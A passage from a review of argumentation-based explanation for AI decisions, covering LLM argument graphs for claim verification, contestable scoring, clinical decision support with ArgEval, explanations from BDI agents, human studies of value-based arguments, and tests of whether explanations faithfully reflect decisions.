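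Han and colleagues' own variant writes its arguments from the standpoint of each actual speaker and reached 78.4 per cent accuracy. It takes the claim's base score from a separate model built to choose between given answers. That model reached 77.0 per cent without any arguments, so the arguments added 1.4 percentage points. When the claim started from 0.5 instead, accuracy fell. They also tested a fact-checking design in which the more credible of two conflicting sources attacks the other and a program computes the grounded extension. A language model then reads all the sources, with the accepted ones marked, and gives the answer. This improved accuracy in many of their tests, but the graph no longer determines the answer, so it cannot explain it as a DF-QuAD tree can.

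Training can also give the arguments more influence over the verdict. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, fix the claim's base score at 0.5 and allow any number of supporters and attackers. A low final strength means false, a high one means true, and anything in between means uncertain, which removes the arbitrary rule about ties. During training, the program computes the claim's strength with DF-QuAD, compares it with the correct label and adjusts the scoring model. A second stage rewards the argument-writing model when the strength lands in the right range. On two datasets, the trained system beat earlier argumentative methods and was competitive with models that answer directly. However, the reward depends on the verdict and the correct label, so a false argument that moves the claim's strength toward the correct label gets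 the same reward as a true one.

### Disputing an argument or a score

A person who disagrees with a verdict can find the part of the graph she disputes, change it and recompute the verdict. Freedman and colleagues give an example from StrategyClaim in which Mixtral wrongly classified a claim as false because of a fallacious attacking argument with a score of 0.9. Lowering the score to 0.5 changed the verdict to true.

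They define two properties that a formula should have for this to work, and call them contestability in a mathematical, not legal, sense. An argument is *pro* the claim if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks, and *con* if the number is odd, so an attacker of an attacker is pro. Raising a pro argument's base score or adding a new pro argument must never lower the claim's strength, and doing the same with a con argument must never raise it. They prove that DF-QuAD has both properties.

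The guarantee covers only the direction of change, so an edit may have no effect. Under DF-QuAD, if one attacking argument already has a strength of 1, adding another changes nothing, however good the new objection is. Quadratic energy satisfies a stricter version of the guarantee, in which every such edit has some effect. Neither formula accounts for whether an edit is correct, so lowering the score of a sound argument can make the verdict worse.

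*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents the method as a public web application. A user types a claim, such as "Ukraine will join the EU before 2030", and sees the tree of arguments with their scores. She can move a slider to change a score, add supporters or attackers, or write an objection in a chat window, which the system turns into an argument at the right place in the tree. She can also upload documents for the model to draw on. The settings allow up to four supporters and four attackers for each argument, a depth of one or two, and a choice of three formulas. The application handles only yes-or-no questions, serves one user at a time and works only with OpenAI models. The paper describes a demonstration and reports no accuracy tests or user study.

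The effect of an edit depends on where the user attaches it. In the position paper *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026) imagine a system that recommends a drug for two reasons: the patient's symptoms match a condition, and the drug treats that condition. A doctor attacks the second reason by adding that the patient has a contraindication. They write that this could reverse the recommendation.

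Some made-up scores can show whether it does. Suppose the recommendation has a base score of 0.5, each reason 0.8 and the contraindication 0.9. Under DF-QuAD, the recommendation's strength is 0.98 before the doctor's edit. When she uses the contraindication to attack the second reason, that reason falls from 0.8 to 0.08, but the recommendation only falls to 0.91. If she attacks the recommendation directly instead, it falls to 0.53, and the system still recommends the drug.

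Her attack on the second reason fails because the graph treats two premises of one reason as independent supporters. Matching symptoms are not a reason to give a drug that does not work. In assumption-based argumentation, both premises could belong to a single argument, and defeating either would defeat the whole argument. Her attack on the recommendation fails because the two supporters have a combined strength of 0.96, and her attack would need a higher score to overrule them. A value ordering with safety at the top would let one safety objection defeat any number of lesser reasons. With scores, an objection can act as a veto only if somebody sets its score close to 1.

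Vasileiou and colleagues list what researchers still need to measure, including whether inspecting and correcting a graph takes longer than working without the system, and whether people and systems together make fewer errors than either alone.

### One graph for many cases

An edit in ArgLLM-App affects one verdict. If the model writes a fallacious argument again tomorrow, someone has to correct it again. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, address this with a system called ArgEval, which builds its graphs once from policy documents and then applies them to every case. They tested it on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour:

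1. From four clinical guidelines, a language model extracts the possible treatments and the passages that mention each one. It found 179 entries, and the researchers kept nine common treatments.
2. For each treatment, the model writes arguments for and against, with a base score and a condition for each. One argument against surgery applies only if the tumour involves a critical area of the brain or the patient scores below 50 on the Karnofsky scale, a measure of how well someone copes with daily life.
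3. For each patient, the model reads the case description and extracts the facts that the conditions mention.
4. A program deletes every argument whose condition does not hold, along with anything attached to it, and DF-QuAD computes a strength for each treatment.

The system can also guide step 2 with an argumentation scheme, like the ones for proposing an action. This scheme recommends a treatment that has a net benefit for the patient if no incompatible alternative is better. One of its critical questions is about contraindications.

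The test cases were 360 made-up patients, covering every combination of four ages, three results of a genetic test, five Karnofsky scores, three tumour locations and two sexes. An algorithm labelled each treatment as recommended, maybe recommended or not recommended, based on rules that an oncologist had reviewed. The table shows the share of scores that matched these labels for two open-weight language models.

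| Method | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Model scores each treatment directly | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| New argument graph for each patient, best of four settings | 0.868 | 0.862 |
| ArgEval, best of eight settings | 0.849 | 0.882 |
| ArgEval, worst of eight settings | 0.443 | 0.628 |

The best setting with Qwen3-30B had the highest match rate of all, and the model generated about a quarter as much text as when it scored treatments directly. But the results depend heavily on the settings, and a hospital would have to choose them before seeing the results. Adding the argumentation scheme helped in two of the four comparisons with a neutral starting score and hurt in the other two. Dejl and colleagues say the results vary because an error in a general graph affects every patient.

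Letting the model set the treatment's base score lowered the match rate in all eight comparisons, the opposite of its effect in claim verification. Here the model scores the treatment before it receives any information about the patient, and a treatment that is good in general may be wrong for that patient.

The match rate is also lenient. A score from 0.5 to 1 matches "recommended", 0.25 to 0.75 matches "maybe recommended" and 0 to 0.5 matches "not recommended". If these ranges include their end points, a system that gave every treatment 0.5 would match every label. Dejl and colleagues also measured how well each method ranked the treatments, which would expose such a system. The best ArgEval settings did well on that measure too.

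To test corrections, they took a setting with a middling match rate of 0.801 and looked at one patient for whom it wrongly ranked surgery and 60 gray of radiotherapy above a suitable drug. For the radiotherapy, the graph contained the right objection, that older patients usually do better with 40 gray, but four supporting arguments outweighed it, so they slightly raised the scores of the attacking arguments and lowered those of the supporting ones. For surgery, the graph contained the right contraindications, but the model had not recognised that they apply to a tumour in the thalamus, so they clarified the descriptions of two facts the model had to extract.

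These edits raised the match rate over all 360 patients to 0.878, higher than any other method with the same language model. The gain from one case is this large partly because of the test's design. A third of the patients have a tumour in the thalamus and the others differ from the corrected patient in only a few respects, while real patients vary more. The researchers also chose edits they expected to be right, and a mistaken edit would spread to other patients in the same way.

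A user of ArgEval can therefore dispute the list of options, an argument, its score, the condition under which it applies, or a fact about the patient. Correcting a fact changes one decision, but the other edits change every later decision they apply to. Dejl and colleagues leave a study with real users for future work.

### Scores from a person's preferences

In all these systems, the base scores reflect a model's rating of how convincing an argument is, not how much anyone cares about it. *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* (Civit, Rago and colleagues, 2026) instead derives the scores from a person's ranking of the arguments. Bench-Capon and Atkinson warned against treating a value as a number that measures an argument's strength, and this method shows what such a conversion involves.

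The user ranks the arguments, and can mark one as "preferred" or "much preferred" to the next. Each argument x then gets a distance d(x). The top argument has distance 1, each "preferred" step adds a fixed amount, such as 1, and each "much preferred" step adds more, such as 3. If D is the distance of the lowest argument, and H and L are the highest and lowest scores allowed, the base score is:

L + (H − L) × (D − d(x)) / (D − 1)

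Their example is a robot that feeds a patient and has to choose between a slow and a fast pace. There are six arguments, two for each of three concerns:

- Safety: the patient is vulnerable and must avoid stress, and eating quickly carries a small risk of swallowing problems.
- Relaxation: eating slowly does not stress the patient, and telling a visiting niece something important would help the patient relax.
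- Enjoyment: eating slowly is boring, and it leaves less time with the niece.

Suppose the user much prefers the safety arguments to the relaxation arguments, and prefers the relaxation arguments to the enjoyment arguments. The distances are 1, 4 and 5. With limits of 0.8 and 0.2, the base scores are 0.8, 0.35 and 0.2. Under quadratic energy, slow feeding has a strength of 0.54 and fast feeding 0.40, so the robot feeds the patient slowly. If every argument had a base score of 0.5, the robot would choose the fast pace by a margin of 0.005. It also chooses the fast pace if the user puts relaxation first and safety last, with strengths of 0.63 for fast feeding and 0.50 for slow feeding.

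The robot can truthfully explain that it is going slowly because the user puts safety first. However, the user's ranking does not determine the limits or the step size, and Civit and colleagues found that these choices sometimes reverse the decision. The choice of formula changes the decision more often. In 30,000 random combinations of rankings and settings, the quadratic energy and DF-QuAD formulas gave the same pace 81 to 85 per cent of the time, depending on whether the limits were symmetrical around 0.5.

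Scores also allow several lesser reasons to outweigh a greater one. Suppose the traveller ranks comfort above speed above economy, and scores range from 0.8 to 0.2, so that the three values score 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. If the train has one supporter, for comfort, and the plane has two, both for speed, quadratic energy chooses the plane (0.75 against 0.70), while DF-QuAD chooses the train (0.90 against 0.875). Under Bench-Capon's rule of defeat, comfort would win however many arguments there were for speed. Many people do reason by adding up lesser considerations, but if the traveller means her ranking strictly, choosing the plane contradicts it.

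Civit and colleagues rank arguments and leave ranking values directly to later work. They have not yet tested the method with users.

### Which systems faced a conflict of values

Most of the tests have little to do with values, because they check answers against a label.

| System | Test material | Conflict between values? |
|---|---|---|
| Argumentative language models | true and false claims | no |
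| ArgLLM-App | none reported | no |
| Trained version with "uncertain" verdicts | claims labelled true, false or uncertain | no |
| Han and colleagues' variants | outcomes of debates and court cases, fact-checking | no |
| ArgEval | treatments for made-up patients, labelled by rules | not directly |
| Scores from preferences | simulated rankings for one feeding decision | yes |

The debates in Han and colleagues' test often depend on values, but the task is to predict who won. The feeding robot is the only example in which the outcome depends on how a person ranks competing concerns, and the researchers, not a language model, supplied the arguments in that example.

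ArgEval comes closest to combining the two, since choosing a treatment for a fatal tumour involves trading the length of life against its quality. But its made-up patients differ only in age, genetic test result, Karnofsky score, tumour location and sex, with no record of their wishes. The argumentation scheme also includes the question of whether a treatment has a net benefit, which presupposes a way of weighing benefits against harms. A patient who would accept a shorter life in return for less time in hospital would have to add an argument and supply its score herself.

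*CLASH* (2025), a benchmark of high-stakes dilemmas, could be used to test such a system. It gives one value-based reason for an action and one against it, which a language model drafts and trained inspectors revise with a checklist. The two reasons would fit directly into a graph as one supporter and one attacker. A good test would give the system several value orderings for the same dilemma and check whether its decision changes exactly when the ordering requires it. Accuracy would be the wrong measure because people with different value orderings can reasonably choose differently.

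## Presenting the explanation to a person

Once an agent has selected its reasons, it still has to decide how to put them to a person. It can give one reason or several. It can mention what it believed, what it wanted or what it preferred, and it can make a single statement or answer questions one at a time. Researchers have tested some of these choices on people, mostly using agents that have values but no argument graph. Their tests measure different things:

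- Liking: which explanation people prefer or rate as good.
- Trust: how far people say they would rely on the agent.
- Understanding: how well people grasp why the agent acted. Most studies ask people to rate this themselves.
- Prediction: whether people can say correctly what the agent would do in a new situation.

### Valuings and the coffee example

The psychologist Bertram Malle, who studied how people explain their own behaviour, distinguished three kinds of reason: desires, beliefs and *valuings*. Valuings "directly indicate the positive or negative affect toward the action or its outcome". "I wanted coffee" is a desire, "the shop was open" is a belief, and "I like good coffee" is a valuing. In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues built all three into a *belief-desire-intention agent*, a common design in which a program stores beliefs, goals and the plans it has committed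 to.

In their example, Jo, an academic visiting another university, needs coffee. The agent's *goal tree* has "get coffee" at the top and three options below it. Each option is a sequence of steps, such as going to the shop, paying and getting the coffee. The designers attach a condition to each option and annotate the option with the coffee's quality, its cost and its distance from Jo's current location.

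| Option | Available if | Quality | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen machine | a staff card is available | bad | none |
| Machine in Ann's office | Ann is in | good | none |
| Coffee shop | Jo has money | very good | high |

Suppose someone asks why the agent did a particular action, such as paying in the shop. The algorithm collects reasons from the tree and from the record of what the agent did:

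1. It takes the facts that made the action possible.
2. At each choice that led to the action, it takes the condition that made the chosen option available and the failed conditions that ruled out other options. For every option that was available but not chosen, it adds a valuing, namely that the agent preferred the chosen one.
3. It adds the goals that the action served, leaving out "get coffee" when the more specific "get shop coffee" covers it.
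4. It adds *links*, which are later steps that the action made possible.
5. It adds any options that the agent tried without success.

If Ann is out, the main reasons Jo goes to the shop are that he has money, that Ann is not in her office, and that he prefers shop coffee to kitchen coffee. The valuing compares the shop only with the kitchen, because Ann's machine is not available, so a listener cannot tell where Jo would have gone if Ann had been in. Jo cares most about getting real coffee instead of the kitchen's substitute, and next about saving money. If quality has only those two grades, he would choose Ann's coffee, which is as good as the shop's and costs less. If it has the three grades in the table, he would choose the shop's coffee for its higher quality. Winikoff and colleagues let this preference depend on the context, including how much money Jo has and how far away each machine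 is.

A second algorithm turns the reasons into English. If one attribute always matters most, the agent can say that the shop has the best coffee and that quality is the most important attribute. If other attributes can outweigh it, the agent can say that it chose worse coffee, despite caring most about quality, because the kitchen was cheaper and closer. Lower-ranked values could never outweigh the top one in this way under the rule of defeat in value-based argumentation.

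This method uses values but no argument graph, so it is a useful comparison. The designers supply the preferences between options, and the algorithm reports the ones that affected the choice. It has no attacks, so it cannot directly represent an objection to a reason. If Ann minds visitors using her coffee pods, the designers have to add that as a condition or an annotation. In an argument graph, her objection would be another argument, which a further argument could answer. However, the goal tree contains the order of the steps, and the record of the agent's actions includes failed attempts. Most of the argument graphs in earlier sections leave out both.

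### Which reasons people prefer

Winikoff and colleagues first surveyed 109 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They divided them into three groups, and each group read that the agent had got coffee from a different place. Participants then ranked five explanations. For coffee from Ann's office, the explanations were roughly these:

| Contents | Example |
|---|---|
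| Valuing and belief | This is the best coffee available, and I had no money. |
| General valuing | This is the best coffee available. |
| Specific valuing | It is better than the kitchen's and cheaper than the shop's. |
| Beliefs | I had no money, and Ann was in. |
| Goal and belief | I wanted coffee, and Ann was in. |

Participants ranked the first and third explanations above the rest. The general valuing came last, except in the group whose agent had gone to the shop, where it was a good explanation. In two of the three groups, people preferred the valuing with a belief to the specific valuing alone. Including a valuing was therefore not enough by itself, but it helped when people could learn from it how the options compared.

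Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, ran a second survey about an imaginary phone assistant called SAM. Participants, whom they recruited through university lectures, email and social media, had to imagine that they usually walked or cycled home and that SAM had just bought them a bus ticket. The longest explanation had four kinds of element:

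- Beliefs: there was no bicycle available, but there was money.
- Valuing: the bus was quicker than walking, and SAM believed that speed mattered most to the user.
- Link: the user needed a ticket to take the bus.
- Desire: SAM wanted to let the user catch the bus.

| Explanation | Place in the ranking |
|---|---|
| Beliefs and valuing | first |
| All four elements | joint second |
| Valuing only | joint second |
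| Beliefs only | joint last |
| Beliefs and desire | joint last |

Winikoff and Sidorenko estimate that including a valuing multiplied the odds that people would prefer an explanation by about eleven. Beliefs multiplied the odds by 2.3 and desires by 1.7, while links cut them by about two thirds. Five explanations allow only four independent comparisons, just enough to estimate these four effects. The figure for valuings therefore amounts to the difference in preference between the "beliefs and valuing" explanation and the "beliefs only" one. The figure for links depends on a single explanation, which was also the longest, and the researchers accept that people may have disliked its length rather than the links.

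They also conclude that single-factor explanations are too short. Several earlier systems gave only one belief or one goal, but here the favourite explanation was longer than either of its parts. This is good evidence for combining two kinds of reason, but weaker evidence about the number of reasons, because the "beliefs only" explanation already had two beliefs. For the thrifty traveller, the equivalent combination would be "the train is more comfortable than the plane, and the cheaper coach arrives too late".

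Most of these results are about how much participants liked the explanations, although they also rated how believable, acceptable and comprehensible each one was. They answered only one question about trust, after seeing all five explanations, so the answers do not show which explanation increased trust. The survey also did not ask whether SAM was right about what mattered to the user. Speed may well not matter most to someone who usually walks home, but the valuing at least gives her a specific mistake to correct.

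### Answering "why X rather than Y?"

Questions about an agent's choice often have an alternative in mind. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, answers them by starting from the full explanation and removing whatever does not bear on the difference between the two actions. Suppose the agent fetched its own staff card in order to use the kitchen machine. The full explanation has six parts:

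- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
- It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
- It preferred the kitchen to the shop.

If a person asks why the agent fetched its own card rather than a colleague's, the answer keeps only two parts of the full explanation, that the agent had its own card and that it preferred using that card. On 1,000 randomly generated trees, the median length of such contrastive answers stayed roughly constant once the full explanation had more than ten parts.

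Davies and Esfandiari, in *Ex-Plan* (2026), add the event that ruled out the alternative. Their example is a household robot that ordered beer online, and the question is why it did not get one from the fridge. Their method has four steps:

1. Find the plan that produced the actual action. Here it is the plan for an empty fridge.
2. Find a plan that would have produced the alternative. If there are several, take the one whose conditions are most similar to the actual plan's.
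3. List the conditions that the alternative plan requires and the actual plan does not.
4. For each condition, search the record backwards for the last event that made it false before the robot chose its plan.

The answer is that the robot had noticed there was no beer in the fridge. Davies and Esfandiari leave out the condition that the robot is not already holding a beer, which should also be on the list by the definition in step 3. The omission doesn't change the answer, because that condition was true and step 4 finds no event that made it false.

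In another of their examples, a car turns left at a junction instead of taking its usual right turn. The method finds that the car dropped its belief that it should turn right, but this hardly explains the turn. A more useful explanation is the traffic report that caused the change. An optional step can look further back for the report if the record links events to the plans behind them.

A more serious limitation is that the method explains only why an alternative was unavailable. When the robot could have followed either plan, its choice depends on its values, but Davies and Esfandiari acknowledge that Ex-Plan cannot always explain why the robot preferred one. They ran the method on three simulated scenarios and did not test its answers on people.

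Winikoff tested his contrastive answers on people. He collected 161 responses online and analysed 104 after excluding people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust. Participants read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group received full explanations, one received contrastive explanations and one received none. At the end, all participants compared the full and contrastive versions side by side.

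| Measure | Contrastive compared with full |
|---|---|
| Preference | contrastive in two scenarios, full in two, no clear preference in two |
| Rated quality and level of detail | no significant difference |
| Trust, on a five-point scale | higher for both systems (3.5 against 3.0, and 3.67 against 3.17) |
| Self-rated understanding | higher in one scenario of six |
| Belief that the system acted correctly | higher in two scenarios of six |

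The effect on trust is the clearest result. The result for understanding is weak, since one significant difference in six tests could easily be chance. The drone result also needs some caution, because in two of the three drone scenarios, as printed, the drone is delivering supplies, but the full explanation gives its task as guiding a first responder. Some participants may have trusted the full explanations less because of this mistake rather than their length.

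One scenario shows why preferences varied. The robot flips a pancake with a spatula, and its contrastive explanation is only "I did this because I have a spatula", which answers someone who wondered why it did not toss the pancake. Someone who wondered why it flipped the pancake at that moment needs to know that the first side was done, and only the full explanation mentions that. Most people preferred the full explanation. Winikoff recommends that the system let the user specify which alternative the explanation should address.

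Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who read full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read none. Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or complex. None of the explanations in this study included a valuing, so the results do not show how people respond to a contrastive answer based on values.

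### Liking, trust, understanding and prediction

The three surveys measured the following:

| Survey | Measures |
|---|---|
| Coffee | liking |
| Phone assistant | liking, self-rated comprehensibility, trust |
| Pancake robot and drone | liking, trust, self-rated understanding, belief that the system acted correctly |

These measures can give different results. In the last survey, people trusted a system more when it gave contrastive explanations, but did not consistently prefer them. Winikoff also cites an experiment by Omeiza and colleagues on self-driving cars. Contrastive explanations did not significantly improve understanding in that experiment, but they helped people judge who was accountable for a collision or near miss.

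More trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it. The robot and the drone behaved sensibly in every scenario, so Winikoff could interpret higher trust as a good result. To test whether explanations help people trust a system appropriately, researchers would also need scenarios where the system makes a bad choice and a good explanation should lower trust.

None of the three papers tests whether an explanation helps people predict the agent's decisions. Such a test could ask participants to read why Jo went to the shop for coffee while Ann was out, then say where he would go when Ann was in. People who knew only that he preferred the shop to the kitchen would have to guess. People who knew how he ranked quality, cost and distance could work it out, provided they also knew how finely he graded quality. People might like a longer explanation less but still make better predictions after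 reading it.

### Finding the difference through dialogue

An agent that doesn't know what puzzles its listener can let the listener ask questions. In *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue*, Dennis and Oren (2022) design a dialogue between two participants who may have different ideas of what a program believed, perceived and planned. Each participant has its own version of the program's run, called a trace, and they reveal their traces to each other bit by bit until they find a difference.

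In their first example, a robot has to travel to a waypoint and then to a site where it will drill for a sample. The human asks why it did not make the second move, and the robot asks why she expected it to. She says the plan for moving on applied because the robot was at the waypoint, had the goal of reaching the drilling site, and was on safe terrain. The robot agrees with the first two points but not the third, because shortly before, it had perceived that the terrain was no longer safe. Since they have found where they disagree, the human does not have to read the rest of the trace.

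The rules allow a participant to explain an action by the plan behind it, a plan by the beliefs that triggered it, and a belief by a perception or an earlier plan. Explanations therefore lead back in time, and Dennis and Oren prove that every dialogue ends. They also prove that if the participants disagree about an action, some dialogue will trace the disagreement to a plan that one of them does not know, or to a difference in plan priorities or perceptions.

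Plan priorities here play a similar role to a value ordering, and the dialogue handles them less well. In the second example, a robot inspects a nuclear waste store in which both the walls and the barrels are due for inspection. The human thinks the walls have priority, but the robot inspects the barrels because its program gives the two tasks equal priority and chooses at random between equal plans. The dialogue ends when the human states the priority she assumed. The robot can now work out where they differ, but the dialogue includes no step in which it tells her. Dennis and Oren say that this would be easy to do but treat it as outside the scope of the dialogue. The rules also include no way to ask why one plan has priority over another. A valuing, such as "I prefer the shop because its coffee is better", would be a natural answer to that question.

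The human in these examples is a second program. Dennis and Oren assume that both participants apply the program's rules correctly, so the proofs do not cover someone who forgets a fact or makes a mistake in reasoning. Many of the dialogues their system generated contained digressions, and Dennis and Oren chose the two printed examples because these made sense intuitively. They also propose that participants ask "why?" only about points on which they disagree. Davies and Esfandiari object that users may still have to ask a long series of questions to reach the decisive event, which Ex-Plan looks for directly. Nobody has compared the two approaches in a study with users.

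### Do people judge arguments as the models predict?

An agent that explains itself through value-based arguments is more convincing if its listeners weigh arguments roughly as the formal model does. In *Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people's assessment of argument strength*, Bodanza and Freidin (2023) ran four experiments to test whether people do this, using Argentine university students with no background in logic or argumentation theory. They compared the value-based framework with a simpler rule, which ignores attacks between arguments and predicts that people accept the arguments that promote the value they care about most.

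| Experiment | Students | Case | Correct predictions, framework | Correct predictions, values alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | taking someone's insulin | 70% | 72% |
| 2 | 62 | the same, with values rated from 1 to 10 | 69% | 63% |
| 3 | 56 | illegally obtained evidence | 49% | 60% |
| 4 | 74 | evidence for conviction or acquittal | 33–37% | 64–77% |

The figures for the fourth experiment use a looser test, in which a prediction succeeds if a student chooses at least one of the predicted arguments. When Bodanza and Freidin required the exact set, the framework's predictions never succeeded. They conclude that acceptance follows the importance of the values more than the structure of attacks. The third and fourth experiments support this, but in the first experiment the difference is too small to matter, and in the second the framework did better. Bodanza and Freidin suggest that asking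 students to rate each value separately, instead of comparing the two, gave a poorer measure of their preferences.

The first two experiments used Bench-Capon's insulin case, in which Martina (Hal in the original) takes Carla's insulin to save her own life. In Bench-Capon's analysis, the argument that she may take the insulin if she replaces it promotes the value of property. Only one of the 64 students in the first experiment linked this argument to property alone, while 38 per cent linked it to life and 31 per cent to both. If an agent labels each argument with a single value, many listeners may therefore link the same argument to a different value.

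Another argument in this version is that Martina need not replace the insulin because she might be too poor. In the graph that Bodanza and Freidin use, nothing attacks this argument, so the framework accepts it under every ordering of values. About 1 per cent of the students accepted it in the first experiment and 4 per cent in the second. When the researchers invited missing arguments in the second experiment, 19 students responded. Eleven of them objected to this argument or supported the opposite conclusion, for example because Carla's life would be in danger if she came home to find no insulin. The students were considering arguments that the graph leaves out.

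The third experiment used only two arguments. The first was that X should be convicted because the evidence shows he was responsible, and the second was that the evidence was obtained illegally and cannot be used. Seventy per cent of the students saw the second as an attack on the first, and only 18 per cent saw the first as an attack on the second. If nothing attacks the second argument, the framework accepts it regardless of how evidence and legality are ranked. But 45 per cent of the students accepted only the first argument, 27 per cent only the second and 14 per cent both.

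The disagreement is clearest among the nine students who ranked evidence above legality and read both arguments as Bodanza and Freidin intended. According to the framework, the objection's attack on the argument for conviction fails, so both arguments stand. Eight of the nine students accepted only the argument for conviction.

This matters less for a choice between two actions. Train and Plane attack each other, so the framework also rejects the argument with the lower-ranked value. The difference arises when an objection attacks an argument that does not attack it back. A government that installs speed cameras might acknowledge that the loss of privacy is a valid objection but hold that saving lives outweighs it. People who judge as these eight students did would expect the government to reject the objection, and might take the acknowledgement as doubt about the decision. The evidence is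 limited to nine students and one criminal case, and Bodanza and Freidin suggest that some participants may have felt the conflict ran both ways without reporting it.

Earlier experiments by Rahwan and colleagues complicate another part of the formal account. They found that people accept an argument again once somebody has answered the objection to it, but less strongly than if there had been no objection. If this also holds for explanations, telling the thrifty traveller that the coach is cheaper but arrives too late would inform her better than never mentioning the coach, but leave her slightly less confident in the train. Polberg and Hunter (2017), in *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, add that people can interpret the same dialogue as different argument graphs, partly because speakers leave premises and conclusions unstated.

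All of these experiments measured whether people accept arguments, not whether they understand an agent or can predict what it will do. Someone who would never put speed above comfort can still understand an agent that does, and correctly predict that it will take the plane.

In the fourth experiment, the students judged two versions of a criminal case with the same structure, one beginning with an argument for acquittal and the other with an argument for conviction. About a fifth of them changed the relative importance of evidence and legality between the two versions, usually in a way that strengthened the arguments favourable to the accused. Differences in which arguments they accepted were not statistically significant. Still, if an agent asks a user to rank their values in one case and cites that ranking in the next, the user may no longer hold it.

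## Testing whether the explanation matches how the decision was made

The participants in those experiments judged explanations by reading them, and reading alone cannot show whether an explanation is faithful to how the decision was made. For example, a booking program that always buys the cheapest ticket could come with an explanation about comfort and speed that every traveller likes. Checking that explanation requires comparing it with what the program does. The right comparison depends on how the argument graph relates to the decision.

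### Three ways a graph can relate to a decision

Čyras, Rago and colleagues (2021), in *Argumentative XAI*, a survey of explanations built from argument graphs, sort them into three types.

| Relation to the decision | Their term | One of their examples |
|---|---|---|
| The graph computes it | intrinsic | A film recommender leaves out a film because the argument against recommending it is undefeated |
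| The graph exactly re-expresses the procedure that made it | complete post-hoc | Arguments assign jobs to machines, and an attack between two of them points to a fault in the schedule |
| The graph approximates that procedure | approximate post-hoc | A graph of supporting arguments summarises a Bayesian network, a model of how probabilities depend on each other |

The eldercare robot's explanations, like those for the schedules, are post-hoc, meaning they are produced after the decision. The robot sorts its actions with numerical clauses, and a separate program then restates the result as arguments.

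Čyras and colleagues warn that the types overlap, and the right one can depend on what counts as the decision. For example, the graph of Mixtral's arguments about Kepler's works computes the combined system's verdict, but it cannot explain why Mixtral gives the opposite answer when asked directly.

### Recomputing, proving and measuring agreement

When the graph computes the decision, a faithful explanation must come from the graph that ran, and nothing must alter the outcome afterwards. A tester can save the arguments, attacks and value ordering, recompute the result and compare it with what the agent did. If they differ, another part of the agent determined the action. This can happen by design, as in Han and colleagues' fact-checking system, where a language model gives the final answer.

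The short explanation the user reads needs a separate check because it contains only part of the graph. Čyras and colleagues mention two properties that researchers have proved for some dispute trees. Correctness means that the tree establishes whether its main argument is acceptable, and relevance means that every argument in the tree helps establish this. Both properties concern the status of an argument, but the choice of action may not depend on that argument. A correct and relevant tree can defend "Trevor by train, for his comfort" even though he would take the train without that reason. The tester therefore also has to delete the stated reason and recompute the choice.

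An exact re-expression needs a mapping that is *sound*, meaning the original procedure could reach every result the graph supports, and *complete*, meaning the graph supports every result the procedure could reach. A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions. The theorem about the eldercare robot, for example, fails or does not apply when the robot's preferences are circular. If there are few possible inputs, a program can check them all instead.

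An argument graph can match every choice an agent makes and still give reasons the agent did not use. Suppose the traveller's agent uses no arguments. It deletes every option that arrives late, then goes down her ranking of values and buys the first remaining option that promotes one. With six orderings of the values and a coach that is either late or on time, there are twelve cases, and this program makes the same choice as the graph in all of them. When the coach is late, the comfort lover's graph contains two arguments that defeat it, Late and Train. The program, however, rejected the coach for being late and never considered its comfort, so it did not use the graph's reason that "the train is more comfortable than the coach". The traveller can still use the graph to predict the program's choices, but she needs the program's code or log to find out which reason it used.

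If an explanation is an approximation, the tester has to find out how often it fails and where. Suppose a program always picks the cheapest ticket, and the train was cheaper than the plane on 90 of the last 100 trips. A graph that ranks comfort above speed would match the program's choice on those 90 trips but give the wrong reason each time. The other ten trips expose the error, and a tester can create more such cases by changing the prices. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly warns that LIME, a popular tool that fits a simple linear model to a complex one to estimate how much each input matters, may not explain the complex model faithfully.

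### Changing a value or a premise

Testers can also change an input and check whether the decision and the explanation change together. This works for all three relations if they first use the explanation to predict the result. If the comfort lover swaps comfort and speed in her ranking, she should fly, and the new explanation should cite speed. If she swaps speed and economy, she should still take the train.

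| | The decision changes | The decision stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation predicted a change | the stated reason may be the real one | the stated reason did not drive the decision |
| The explanation predicted no change | something unstated affects the decision | the explanation has survived this test |

A tester has to predict the agent's choice from the full graph. The comfort lover would take the train even if the coach were on time, so a tester who expected a different choice might wrongly conclude that the coach's lateness was a pretext. Testers can avoid this mistake by changing reasons in pairs as well as one at a time.

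An agent that contains a language model may give different answers even when nothing has changed, so the tester needs several runs before and after a change to separate its effect from chance.

### Dialectical faithfulness

Some researchers have tried to define faithfulness by the shape of the graph. Kotonya and Toni (2024), in *Towards a Framework for Evaluating Explanations in Automated Fact Verification*, consider a model that judges whether a claim is true, together with an argument graph that explains its verdict. They call the graph *dialectically faithful* if the strength of its case reflects the model's confidence:

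- At top confidence, no argument in the graph contradicts the conclusion of an argument for the verdict.
- At high confidence, the arguments for the verdict are stronger than the arguments attacking them.
- At low confidence, the arguments for the verdict are all weak, or a stronger argument contradicts one of them.

This test would catch a one-sided explanation of a verdict in which the model had little confidence. But a graph can pass without containing the real reason. The cheapest-ticket program has no uncertainty about its choice, so a graph whose only argument is "take the train, for comfort" would pass.

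A faithful graph can also fail these tests. The thrifty traveller's agent is certain about the train because the cheaper coach arrives too late. Its graph contains Coach, which contradicts Train, so it breaks the condition for top confidence. An agent could meet the condition by leaving out the defeated alternative, but users often ask about that alternative. Kotonya and Toni also want graphs to have no cycles, which would exclude most graphs in this field because rival actions normally attack each other, as Train and Plane do.

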